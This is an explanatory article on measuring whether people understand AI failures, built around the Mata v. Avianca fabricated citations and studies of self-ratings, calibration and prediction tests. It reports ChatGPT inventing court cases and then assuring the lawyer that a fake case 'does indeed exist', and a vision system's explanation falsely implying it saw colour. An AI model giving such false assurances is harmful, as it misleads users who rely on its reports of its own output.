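# Measuring whether people understand AI systems' failures

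## What it means to understand why an AI system failed

Psychologists, educators and computer scientists have developed ways to measure whether people understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system gave a wrong answer or took a bad action. In some, people rate their own understanding. In others, they predict a system's errors, find the cause of an error, or take a written test. All of these methods require first deciding what counts as understanding a failure, and a well-documented court case from 2023 helps illustrate that choice.

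### The invented court cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted earlier court decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which he had not used before.

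In *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel described how Schwartz came to cite cases that did not exist. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT for an argument and got general statements of law with no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated names, citations and excerpts of decisions that no court had issued. Schwartz put them in a brief, and a colleague signed it without looking any of them up. Avianca's lawyers soon reported that they could not find most of the cases, yet Schwartz and his colleague stood by them for weeks. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith. The penalty was $5,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

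Courts have seen the same problem many times since. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up, usually called a hallucination. The database held 2,334 decisions in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The words for describing such an episode come largely from software engineering. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, a study of people debriefing a game-playing AI agent, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) distinguished failures from faults. A failure, in their usage, is a decision that the user can see and that falls short of that user's standards, and a fault is the erroneous reasoning behind it. They compared the failure to a symptom and the fault to a disease. "Fault" can usefully cover any underlying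 cause, including bad training data.

In Mata's case, the failure was the list of invented decisions, and the fault lay in how ChatGPT produced them. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which builds an answer by estimating which fragments of text are likely to follow the text already there. The model can rate text in the form of a legal citation as likely even if no such case exists. Schwartz's decision to submit cases he had not read was a human error, separate from ChatGPT's failure.

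Whether an output counts as a failure depends on its purpose. A made-up precedent is a failure in a legal brief but not in a courtroom novel. A failure does not have to cause visible harm, and Khanna and colleagues counted a bad decision as a failure even if the agent later recovered from it. A system can also reach an acceptable output through bad reasoning, which someone who sees only the output cannot detect. This is one reason they wanted people to look for faults as well as symptoms.

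A failure mode is a recurring kind of failure, and inventing sources is a familiar one. A related one is citing real sources for statements they do not contain. *Varghese*, one of the fake opinions, cited some real decisions this way, including one that was about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, described errors ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client.

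A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, what it does well and where it goes wrong. Schwartz testified that he took ChatGPT for "a super search engine", and Fortune (2023) reports that his lawyer used nearly the same words at the hearing. This picture shaped how Schwartz read the evidence. He searched for *Varghese*, could not find it, and cited it anyway. "Maybe it's unpublished," he recalled thinking. "Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." These guesses would be sensible if ChatGPT were a search engine. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review by Robert Hoffman and colleagues of ways to evaluate AI explanations, uses the term "knowledge shields" for arguments that let learners keep a simple and misleading picture despite contrary facts. Schwartz's testimony needs some caution because he was facing sanctions when he gave it, and Castel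 did not believe all of it.

The last term, the error boundary, is the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. It was very hard to see in Schwartz's session because ChatGPT mixed real and invented citations in the same format, and he confirmed two of the cases in his firm's research service. *Measures for explainable AI* describes a similar idea, the "competence envelope", and proposes that people will rely on a system appropriately once they have explored how, when and why it fails.

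Researchers measure understanding in three groups of people. Users, such as Schwartz, put questions to a system and act on its answers. Operators are responsible for running or supervising the system, like the person who chooses and monitors a law firm's AI tools. The public learns about AI failures mostly from the news and forms views about what AI should be allowed to do. A newspaper reader needs to know that chatbots can invent sources, while an operator needs a good idea of how often a particular tool does this, on what kinds of question, and whether last month's update changed anything.

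### Four abilities

"Understanding a failure" can refer to at least four abilities: noticing the failure, predicting it, explaining its cause, or responding well to it.

Noticing means recognising that an output is not good enough. The *Varghese* opinion began with a wrongful-death claim and switched without explanation to a different person's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". A reader needed legal knowledge to notice these faults, but no knowledge of AI.

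Predicting means saying in advance whether the system will get a given case wrong, and explaining means identifying the fault. Responding well covers what a person does about a failure or the risk of one. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in the main legal databases. The question was reasonable, but he asked the system whose output was in doubt, so the same fault could have produced the answer. Looking the case up in a court database or withdrawing the brief would have been a good response.

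Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) proposed a longer list in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. They argued that explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, should define understanding through abilities because abilities can be observed and tested. Their list has six clusters of abilities: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. The two lists correspond as follows.

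| Ability | Example from the invented cases | Nearest cluster in Speith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Seeing that *Varghese* cannot be a real decision | Assessing |
| Predicting | Expecting invented citations before typing "show me more cases" | Predicting |
| Explaining | Saying that ChatGPT composed likely text and did not look the cases up | Explaining |
| Responding | Checking every citation elsewhere and withdrawing the brief | Intervening, in part |

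The lists differ at the bottom and the top. In the longer list, recognizing means knowing what an output refers to, such as that a number is a job applicant's rank. People must be able to do this before they can notice anything wrong with the output, but most tests don't check whether they can. Designing means being able to specify a system's components and how they work together. Speith and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this ability in people. They added that training a deep neural network does not qualify, because the people who train one do not specify how it functions. By that standard, even the engineers who build chatbots do not fully understand them, so it would be odd to expect it of users.

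Responding to a failure fits Speith and colleagues' categories least neatly. They use "intervening" to mean acting on a system to reach a goal, either by changing its inputs or by changing how it processes them. But much of what a sensible user does after a failure leaves the system unchanged, such as checking elsewhere, warning a colleague, or giving up the tool for that task. Speith and colleagues treat these steps as things that a good assessment makes possible. For failures, they deserve a separate category, because people often notice a problem and then handle it badly.

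Speith and colleagues arranged their clusters as a pyramid, with the more demanding abilities higher up, but allowed that a person can have a higher ability without a lower one. The same is true of understanding AI failures. An AI engineer may be able to explain exactly how a chatbot comes to invent court cases but not recognize that a particular legal argument is nonsense, while a judge may recognize the nonsense but not be able to explain how the chatbot produced it. A single score for "understanding" would hide this difference, so it is better to measure the abilities separately.

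### Trust, satisfaction, reliance and AI literacy

Studies of people and AI often measure something related to understanding and report it as understanding. Satisfaction is the measure most likely to be mistaken for understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* they sufficiently understand a system, and warns that people can feel satisfied while their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

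Trust is an attitude towards the system. On the trust scale in the same review, people rate their agreement with statements such as "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Anyone who strongly agrees with that about a chatbot has high trust and a poor mental model. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, and overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. People can understand a system and still rely on it inappropriately, or rely on it appropriately without understanding it. For example, a junior lawyer who looks up every citation because the firm requires it is relying on the chatbot appropriately, but may have no idea why the rule exists. Good performance doesn't prove understanding either. In a 1988 experiment by Berry and Broadbent, cited in the review, people could control a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited and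 even incorrect.

AI literacy is broader than any of these. It usually covers knowing what AI is, where it is used, roughly how it works and what ethical questions it raises. A person could do well on a general AI literacy test without knowing that a chatbot can invent a court case, or could know that and nothing else about AI.

### Four hard cases

A definition built on four abilities should give sensible verdicts on people who have some of them and lack others.

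A person can know that chatbots hallucinate and still submit a chatbot's work to a court without checking it. In 2024 Minnesota's attorney general submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies communication and technology, in defence of a state law against political deepfakes. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third, because Hancock had drafted it with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had not checked the references. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded his testimony in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025). The judge, Laura Provinzino, described him as a credentialed expert on the dangers of AI and misinformation, and observed that he normally ran the citations in his academic articles through reference software but had not done so this time.

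Hancock almost certainly knew that chatbots invent references, and he would probably have scored near the top of any written test on the subject. In terms of the four abilities, he could explain the failure, but on that occasion he neither noticed it nor responded to the risk by applying a check he already used elsewhere. This may partly have been a lapse of attention, which no definition of understanding can rule out. Other people may only be repeating a phrase they have picked up when they say "chatbots hallucinate". Speith and colleagues call this parroting, and suggest asking people to put an explanation in different words or to make predictions about a range of altered cases.

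A Delaware case shows the same gap in how a lawyer responded to an AI failure. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), Markus Brinsa recounts how Richard Rollo, who chaired his law firm's AI subcommittee, filed a brief that cited real cases but included quotations an AI tool had made up. After his opponents pointed out the problem, Rollo filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but declined to send him for training in AI ethics because he had already taken several courses and led the firm's own. Rollo treated the punctuation as the failure, whereas anyone who clearly understood the failure would have suspected every statement about those cases and gone back to read them.

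A person can also predict failures from a surface cue without knowing the cause. A lawyer might learn that general chatbots invent cases and specialist legal products do not. This cue could work quite well for a while, but many specialist products are themselves built on language models, with an added retrieval step that fetches real documents for the model to draw on. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found such tools hallucinating at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures are old for this technology, but the problem persisted in the spring of 2026, when Charlotin's database recorded fabricated cases in filings linked to products from LexisNexis and to CoCounsel, another legal assistant. The lawyer can predict failures only where the cue happens to match the fault, so a test that draws all its questions from those cases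 will overstate the range of failures the lawyer can predict.

A person can understand why an AI system fails without being able to predict each failure, just as geologists understand earthquakes but cannot name the date of the next one. Someone who knows that a chatbot composes citations from likely fragments still could not have picked out Schwartz's two genuine cases by looking at the list. But they can say which requests are riskier, such as those for authorities on an obscure point where few exist, and can conclude that every citation needs checking. It would be unfair to score them on individual predictions that nobody could make. Asking which *kinds* of input are riskier is a better test of their understanding.

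Finally, a person can have a coherent but false story about the system's motives. According to Fortune's headline on the Mata hearing, the lawyers said that AI "tricked them". Schwartz gave Castel two accounts. In May 2023 he swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which Castel read as a claim that the chatbot had misled Schwartz. In June he wrote that it had been responding to prompts "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing". Castel held the change of story against him, but the June account explains the fault much better.

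The trickster story leads people to expect the wrong things, even though it is coherent and may make them feel that they understand the failure. A trickster has something to gain, lies selectively, and might confess under direct questioning. ChatGPT generated its reply about *Varghese* in the same way as the fake case itself, so questioning it further was unlikely to help. Of the four abilities, someone who believes the trickster story may be able to notice the failure, but cannot explain it and will probably respond badly. Scorers should still be careful when people mention motives, because "It wanted to please me" may be a loose way of saying that training rewarded agreeable answers. They can usually find out whether the person means that or something more literal by asking a follow-up question.

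### Does knowing why take more than prediction?

The example of the lawyer with the surface cue raises a question that affects how tests are built. If a person can reliably predict when a system will fail, is there anything left to understand? One can argue in four steps that there is.

1. To know why a system failed is to grasp what the failure depended on, which is the fault.
2. A person who grasps this can say what would have happened if things had been different, at least in similar cases.
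3. People can learn to predict failures purely by watching which inputs go wrong, with no idea of what the failures depend on.
4. People who have learned in that way will have no good basis for an answer once the pattern they observed and the underlying fault come apart.

It follows that a person can predict failures accurately and still not know why they happen.

The claim that observation alone can teach prediction is well supported. Speith and colleagues say that prediction does not necessarily require causal knowledge, although accurate prediction often does in practice. The link between knowing why and handling altered cases also has support in philosophy. Speith and colleagues list following an explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases among the abilities that Alison Hills considers characteristic of understanding why.

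Saying what would have happened in an altered case is itself a kind of prediction, so a critic can object that the argument only separates narrow prediction from broad prediction. This objection seems largely right, and it is helpful for measurement because it means a prediction test can provide evidence that a person understands why a system failed, provided that the test's cases go well beyond those the person has already seen.

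A more practical objection is that, even if this argument is correct, it doesn't matter to ordinary users, who need to know when to check an answer but don't need a theory of language models, just as most drivers don't need a theory of combustion. This objection is strong. A simple rule to look up every citation before filing would have prevented the mistakes of both Schwartz and Hancock. Provinzino advised lawyers to verify AI-generated content, and her advice didn't cover how the technology works. Speith and colleagues also hold that explanations should aim for the kind of understanding the situation requires, which isn't always the most demanding kind.

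A rule learned from one failure can stop working when the situation or the system changes. A lawyer who had learned from Mata's case to confirm that every cited decision exists would have passed the Delaware brief, because every decision it cited did exist. Knowing that the chatbot composes plausible text would have given the lawyer reason to suspect the quotations and summaries too.

Updates also make old expectations too pessimistic. Robert reported that the number of cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The figures count court cases, not errors per question, so lawyers' habits may account for some of the decline. Even so, someone whose predictions are based on the chatbots of 2023 will now expect invented cases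 more often than they occur, and may look for those while missing a real case that the chatbot has misdescribed.

Knowledge of causes can also go out of date. "It cannot look anything up" was a fair explanation of many chatbot errors in early 2023, but it is wrong about a tool with retrieval. An explanation stays correct after an update only if the update doesn't change the features it describes, and people rarely know in advance which features will change. How much people need to know about causes seems to differ between groups. For a user with one stable tool and an easy way to check its answers, being able to predict failures and having a good rule to follow are probably enough. Operators need more than a record of past failures, because they have to decide whether a new version is safe to adopt before anyone has seen it fail.

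### Where the methods come from

The methods for testing these abilities come from several older traditions. Training evaluation measures whether a course changed what people know and do. Instructional design covers what learners should be able to do afterwards and how to teach it. Human factors, the study of people working with machines, contributes tests of whether operators perceive a situation, understand it and can predict what comes next. Within explainable AI, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, recommended having people predict an AI system's decisions and then interviewing them about their reasoning. Any test needs to be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores, for instance when the same person takes it twice or two people mark the same answer. It also needs to be valid, meaning that it measures what it is said to measure. A quiz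 that asked only whether chatbots can invent sources might be very reliable, but it would have little validity as a measure of whether someone will catch an invented source in a brief, since Hancock would presumably have passed it every time.

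## How far people's ratings of their own understanding can be trusted

The simplest way to find out whether people understand an AI system is to ask them. In a self-report measure, people rate their agreement with statements such as "I understand how the system works" or "I know what kinds of error it makes." The scale usually runs from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 or 7 ("strongly agree"). Researchers then average the ratings or count how many people agreed.

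Questions that ask people to rate their own understanding take a minute to answer and suit almost any AI system. Researchers also don't have to write an account of the system's failure to score the answers against. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales identified in Tomáš Lintner's 2024 review relied on self-report. Performance tests, which have right and wrong answers, have become more common since then, but new studies still use self-ratings as outcomes. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw charts meant to explain an AI system's output, with and without added text from a language model. The text raised both their trust and their ratings of their own understanding. The higher ratings could mean that people understood the charts better, or only that they felt they did.

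The wording of a question can also inflate people's ratings. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, not how short-range radio works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* uses this example to argue that people asked about a device's mechanism may instead answer the easier question of how to operate it. Someone who often uses a chatbot could likewise agree that she understands how it works because she knows how to get good answers from it.

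### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people rate their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

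People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. Someone who has heard of "training data" and "neural networks" could easily make that mistake about a chatbot.

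Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to an AI system that estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Participants explored a table in which colours showed how much each fact about a borrower, such as credit history, had raised or lowered the estimate. They then wrote an explanation of how the system behaved, predicted its output in eight cases, and saw how many they had got right. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each step. Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 took part alone online.

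| Average self-rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After exploring the table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After making the predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online ones had lowered their rating. The two groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct predictions respectively, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, who spent about 11 minutes on it, while the online group spent under 7. The online participants mostly kept their ratings until they saw their results, which changed their minds.

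These drops show that the first ratings were unstable, but not exactly how inflated they were. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of each fact about a borrower. Six of the eight test questions required more than that, because participants had to place the estimated risk in the right band of 20 percentage points, so a person could honestly choose 4 and still fail most of the test. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* also found that explaining one phenomenon makes people lower their ratings of how well they understand unrelated ones, so a lower rating doesn't prove that someone has found a particular gap in their knowledge of the AI system.

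### Can people tell what a system is bad at?

Researchers can check people's judgements more directly by planting a fault in the system. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, did this with systems that answer questions about pictures. They gave the systems greyscale pictures while participants saw the same pictures in colour and didn't know about the change. To make sure the missing colour caused the errors, they used only questions that a system had answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale.

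Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the systems' explanations. For each answer, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the system correctly identified colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the general scene, and whether it was competent overall. If the explanations revealed the defect, people who read them should have given low ratings for colour and higher ones for everything else.

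The explanations raised every rating. For the greyscale pictures, the average rating for recognising colours ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 without explanations and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them, depending on the system and the type of picture. Participants rated colour slightly below most other abilities both with and without explanations. The explanations helped most with one system tested on computer-generated scenes, where the gap between the shape and colour ratings grew from 0.39 to 1.02 points. The gap shrank for both systems tested on photographs.

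The explanations often contained misleading evidence. One system, asked what season a greyscale photograph showed, answered autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had no access to the colour green and probably mentioned it because trees usually are green. Any reader would reasonably conclude that the system could see colour.

Even with explanations, the colour ratings stayed well below the midpoint of the scale, so people noticed that something was wrong. They had much more trouble identifying the cause. The design may have made this harder than in ordinary use, because each participant saw answers from different systems, some working in colour and some in greyscale, and never got to know a single system with a consistent defect.

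In other studies, people have readily admitted that they don't understand. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood vessels in mouse brains are flowing or stalled. A simulated AI assistant advised them on 80 videos and was right 75% of the time. Its errors were split evenly between missed stalls and false alarms for one group of players, while nine in ten were missed stalls for a second group and nine in ten were false alarms for a third. Players saw the correct answer after each of the first 40 videos.

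When the researchers asked players afterwards whether they knew what types of errors the assistant was making, 72% disagreed or were unsure. Their answers when asked which error was more common showed that this doubt was justified. 62% said the assistant made both equally often, whatever the true pattern. Of the 33 players who answered this question and whose assistant did favour one kind of error, only nine identified it. Inkpen and colleagues compared the ratings and the answers only for the group as a whole, so it isn't clear whether the players who said they knew were the ones who got it right.

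The Stall Catchers players may have judged themselves more accurately than Chromik and colleagues' participants did because they were asked a narrower question and had learned from 40 rounds of feedback how hard the assistant's errors were to predict. They also had no explanations, which could have made them feel better informed than they were.

### Results from 2026

Neither of those experiments used a modern chatbot, but newer studies have found similar problems. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how much of an AI system's explanations was correct and asked people to predict the system's decisions. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That share fell only to 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although people's predictions were substantially worse. People's ratings were related to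 their accuracy only among those who had fully correct explanations and predicted well, and even then the relationship was weak to moderate.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were correct and rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They were least satisfied with the model's reasoning traces, the working it generates on the way to an answer, and found them helpful 56.5% of the time. They gave their highest ratings to explanations generated separately after the answer, even though these explanations made them worse at detecting wrong answers. People trusted an answer less when they found its reasoning trace unhelpful, but this helped them only because most of those answers were wrong.

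*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers helped people predict how the models would answer altered questions. When people rate their understanding higher after reading an explanation, some of the improvement may therefore be real, but researchers need a test to find out.

### Self-rated and tested AI literacy

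Ratings are a good substitute for tests only if people who rate themselves highly also tend to score highly. Verí looked for studies in which the same people rated their AI literacy and took a test of it, and pooled three correlations: .21 among 120 people, .04 among 514 and .05 among 2,131. The combined correlation was .055, with a 95% interval from -.047 to .156.

A correlation of 1 would mean that test scores rose exactly in step with self-ratings, and 0 would mean that the two had no tendency to rise or fall together. A manager could guess which of two randomly chosen employees knows more about AI by picking the one with the higher self-rating. With a correlation of .055, the manager would be right about 52% of the time if both measures follow a bell curve. At the top of the interval this would be 55%, still not much better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

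A correlation near zero between self-ratings and test scores can arise when some people rate themselves too high and others too low, so it does not show that most people overrate themselves. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, studied 288 teachers and found some who overrated themselves, some who underrated themselves, and some whose ratings matched their scores. Verí reports that the correlations between the parts of their questionnaire and the parts of their test ranged from .07 to .24.

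The evidence for the pooled figure is thin. All three correlations come from one research program, involve German-speaking adults, and use versions of the same questionnaire. The largest study carries 77% of the weight, and its published figures are inconsistent. It reports a p-value of .11, meaning that if there were no real link, a correlation at least this strong would turn up 11% of the time. Verí calculates that with 2,131 people, the p-value should be about .02. Leaving that study out raises the pooled correlation to .107, but the interval then runs from -.747 to .828, which rules out very little.

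Measurement error also brings correlations closer to zero, and Verí did not correct for it, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. In the study of 514 people, scores on the written test, AICOS, correlated at .58 with another test of AI knowledge but at only .04 with self-ratings, so the test was clearly measuring something the self-ratings missed. The same gap is less certain for AI failures, because AI literacy is a much broader subject and people may judge themselves better on a specific question about one tool.

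Smaller studies do little to settle how far self-ratings can be trusted. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a correlation of -.39 between students' self-rated AI literacy and their scores on five multiple-choice questions. The p-value was about .21, which implies that only about a dozen students took part.

### Why self-report is still useful

Verí argues for keeping self-report to measure subjective things, such as confidence, trust or how capable people feel. Confidence is worth measuring because someone who feels sure has little reason to check an answer or ask for help. In the Stall Catchers study, the most common strategy, described by 19 players, was to turn to the assistant when they were unsure. A knowledge test would not show when a person feels unsure enough to do that.

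Questions about habits may also be more informative than questions about ability. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Gabriel Lau and colleagues about how people verify AI output and reflect on it. People with higher scores used more ways of checking claims and judged them more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered tool. But in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-reports about generative AI and about monitoring their own thinking predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did on a science task. The study urges caution about that null result. For now, a questionnaire about checking habits should probably come with a short task in which people have to check something.

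### Measuring overconfidence

Overconfidence is the amount by which people's confidence exceeds their accuracy, so measuring it takes both a rating and a test. The two must use the same units, because researchers can't subtract a score of three correct predictions out of eight from a self-rating of 5 out of 7. Researchers can instead ask people how many of the eight predictions they expect to get right. Someone who expects six and gets three is overconfident by three predictions.

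Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used probabilities instead. Participants read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers measured the calibration and discrimination of these estimates. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers that people call 80% likely to be right are right. Discrimination is how well people separate right answers from wrong ones, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of .5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

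An example shows why both calibration and discrimination are needed. Suppose a chatbot gets six of ten answers right. Ana gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, so her calibration is perfect, but her discrimination is .5 and she can't tell which answers to check. Ben gives the six right answers 90% and the four wrong ones 70%. His average confidence is 82%, which makes him overconfident by 22 percentage points, but his discrimination is perfect, so if he can check only four answers, he will choose the four that are wrong.

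In the experiments, people did poorly on both measures. Their discrimination was between .59 and .60, compared with .75 to .78 for the models' own internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain that overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 55% of them right, so people who expected the models' usual performance would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because discrimination depends on telling right answers from wrong ones within the set.

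Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" used when that confidence was low, people got better at telling them apart, and their confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

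Subtracting people's actual scores from the scores they expected can give a misleading picture of who is most overconfident. Suppose everyone in a class expects to score 60%, but some students are unlucky and score 45%, while others are lucky and score 75%. Subtraction makes the first group look overconfident and the second underconfident, even if they all know the same amount. On another test, both groups would tend to score closer to 60%, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes part of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill overestimate themselves, to regression to the mean, though how much is in dispute. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which examined how Canadian adults judged their own performance on a skills assessment, used regression models rather than difference scores for the same reason.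 Another remedy is to split the test in two, use one half to sort people into stronger and weaker groups, and measure each group's overconfidence on the other half.

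## Tests of whether people can predict an AI system's failures

A prediction test compares the failures people expect from an AI system with the ones it produces. It is a useful check on self-ratings, because people can't do well on it just by feeling that they understand the system. It is also fairly easy to mark, because researchers need only a record of the system's errors, not an explanation of them.

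### The prediction task

To build a test, researchers choose a set of cases, such as 100 questions for a chatbot, run the system on all of them, and record which answers are wrong. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so it is safer to ask each question several times and record how often the answer is wrong. Participants then flag the questions they expect the system to get wrong, and the researchers compare the flags with the record.

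If participants can see the system's answers, a test may measure whether they notice failures rather than whether they can predict them. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can spot a chatbot's mistake about it without knowing anything about chatbots. Researchers often include more failures than people would meet in ordinary use, because they could learn little about anyone's ability from a test with only two failures in 100 cases.

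*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an early, indirect version of this task. Participants decided whether objects were defective, with an AI system recommending an answer each time. They could accept the recommendation or override it, which amounted to predicting that the system had failed. They earned money for correct decisions and lost much more for wrong ones.

Bansal and colleagues studied how two properties of a system's error boundary affect how easily people learn its failures. Parsimony is how simply someone could describe the boundary, which is very simple if the system fails on every red object. Stochasticity is how random the errors are, and is higher if the system fails on only some red objects. They also varied the number of features that describe each object. People find it harder to understand a system accurately as its error boundary becomes more complex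 and random. A low score on a prediction test may therefore reflect an unpredictable system more than an inattentive user, and scores from tests on different systems aren't directly comparable.

### Scoring hits and false alarms

Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A user flags 30 questions, and 12 of those are real errors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
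| Chatbot is right | 18 | 62 | 80 |

The user correctly judged 74 of the 100 questions, flagging 12 of the chatbot's 20 errors and leaving 62 of its 80 correct answers unflagged, for an accuracy of 74%. A user who flagged nothing would score 80%, because the chatbot is right 80% of the time, so simple accuracy is higher for someone who finds no errors than for someone who finds 12.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting two rates. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the user flagged, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the user flagged, here 18 out of 80, or 22.5%. The user who flagged nothing has 0% on both rates, and one who flagged everything would have 100% on both, so neither distinguishes errors from correct answers.

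The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For this user, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.225) is −0.76, so d' is about 1.0. A d' of 0 means the user flagged errors and correct answers at the same rate, and higher values mean better discrimination. If people's levels of suspicion follow bell curves with equal spread for errors and correct answers, a d' of 1.0 means a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious to them than a randomly chosen correct answer about 76% of the time. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the figure was only 59% to 60%, which corresponds to a d' of 0.3 to 0.4.

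The main advantage of d' is that it separates the ability to spot errors from the willingness to flag them. A more cautious user might flag 16 of the 20 errors but also 35 of the 80 correct answers. This user's d' is also about 1.0, although the accuracy of the predictions drops to 61%. Which user is better depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A lawyer would probably prefer the cautious one, because looking up a genuine case wastes a few minutes, while filing an invented one can lead to sanctions.

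All of these scores are uncertain when a test contains few failures. If someone correctly predicts 12 of 20 failures, the 95% interval for their hit rate runs from about 39% to 78%. Many studies give each person only 15 to 20 questions in total, so researchers can compare groups but can't learn much about any one person.

### Grading how wrong a prediction is

*Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, tested a way of scoring predictions that distinguishes near misses from larger errors. Sujay Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed the method the year before. The 69 participants, none with a background in AI, watched an AI agent play an expanded version of tic-tac-toe and predicted its next move 17 times. The agent gave each possible move a value, which was its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. The score for a prediction was the difference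 in value between the agent's actual move and the predicted one.

Suppose the agent values its chosen square at 40, a second square at 38 and a third at −10. Someone who predicts the second square has an error of 2, and someone who predicts the third has an error of 50. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both people the same score, although the first seems to have understood the agent's priorities.

About half the participants saw the original explanations of the agent's play, and the rest saw a redesigned version that listed the agent's five best options for its previous move. The groups differed noticeably on one of the 17 predictions under right-or-wrong scoring and on six under the finer score. The list helped on three of those six, when the game continued along the same lines. On the other three, the game had just changed direction, and people who relied on the list did worse. Hamid and colleagues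 identified the six differences from charts, and comparing 17 pairs of charts will probably produce a few differences by chance. But the pattern makes sense, and right-or-wrong scoring would have missed most of it.

The task was to predict the agent's moves, not its failures, and the scoring would be hard to apply to chatbots. A game agent assigns a value to every square, but a chatbot doesn't normally provide a comparable value for every answer it could have given. Researchers could instead ask people how likely each answer is to be wrong, or give more weight to serious failures than to trivial ones.

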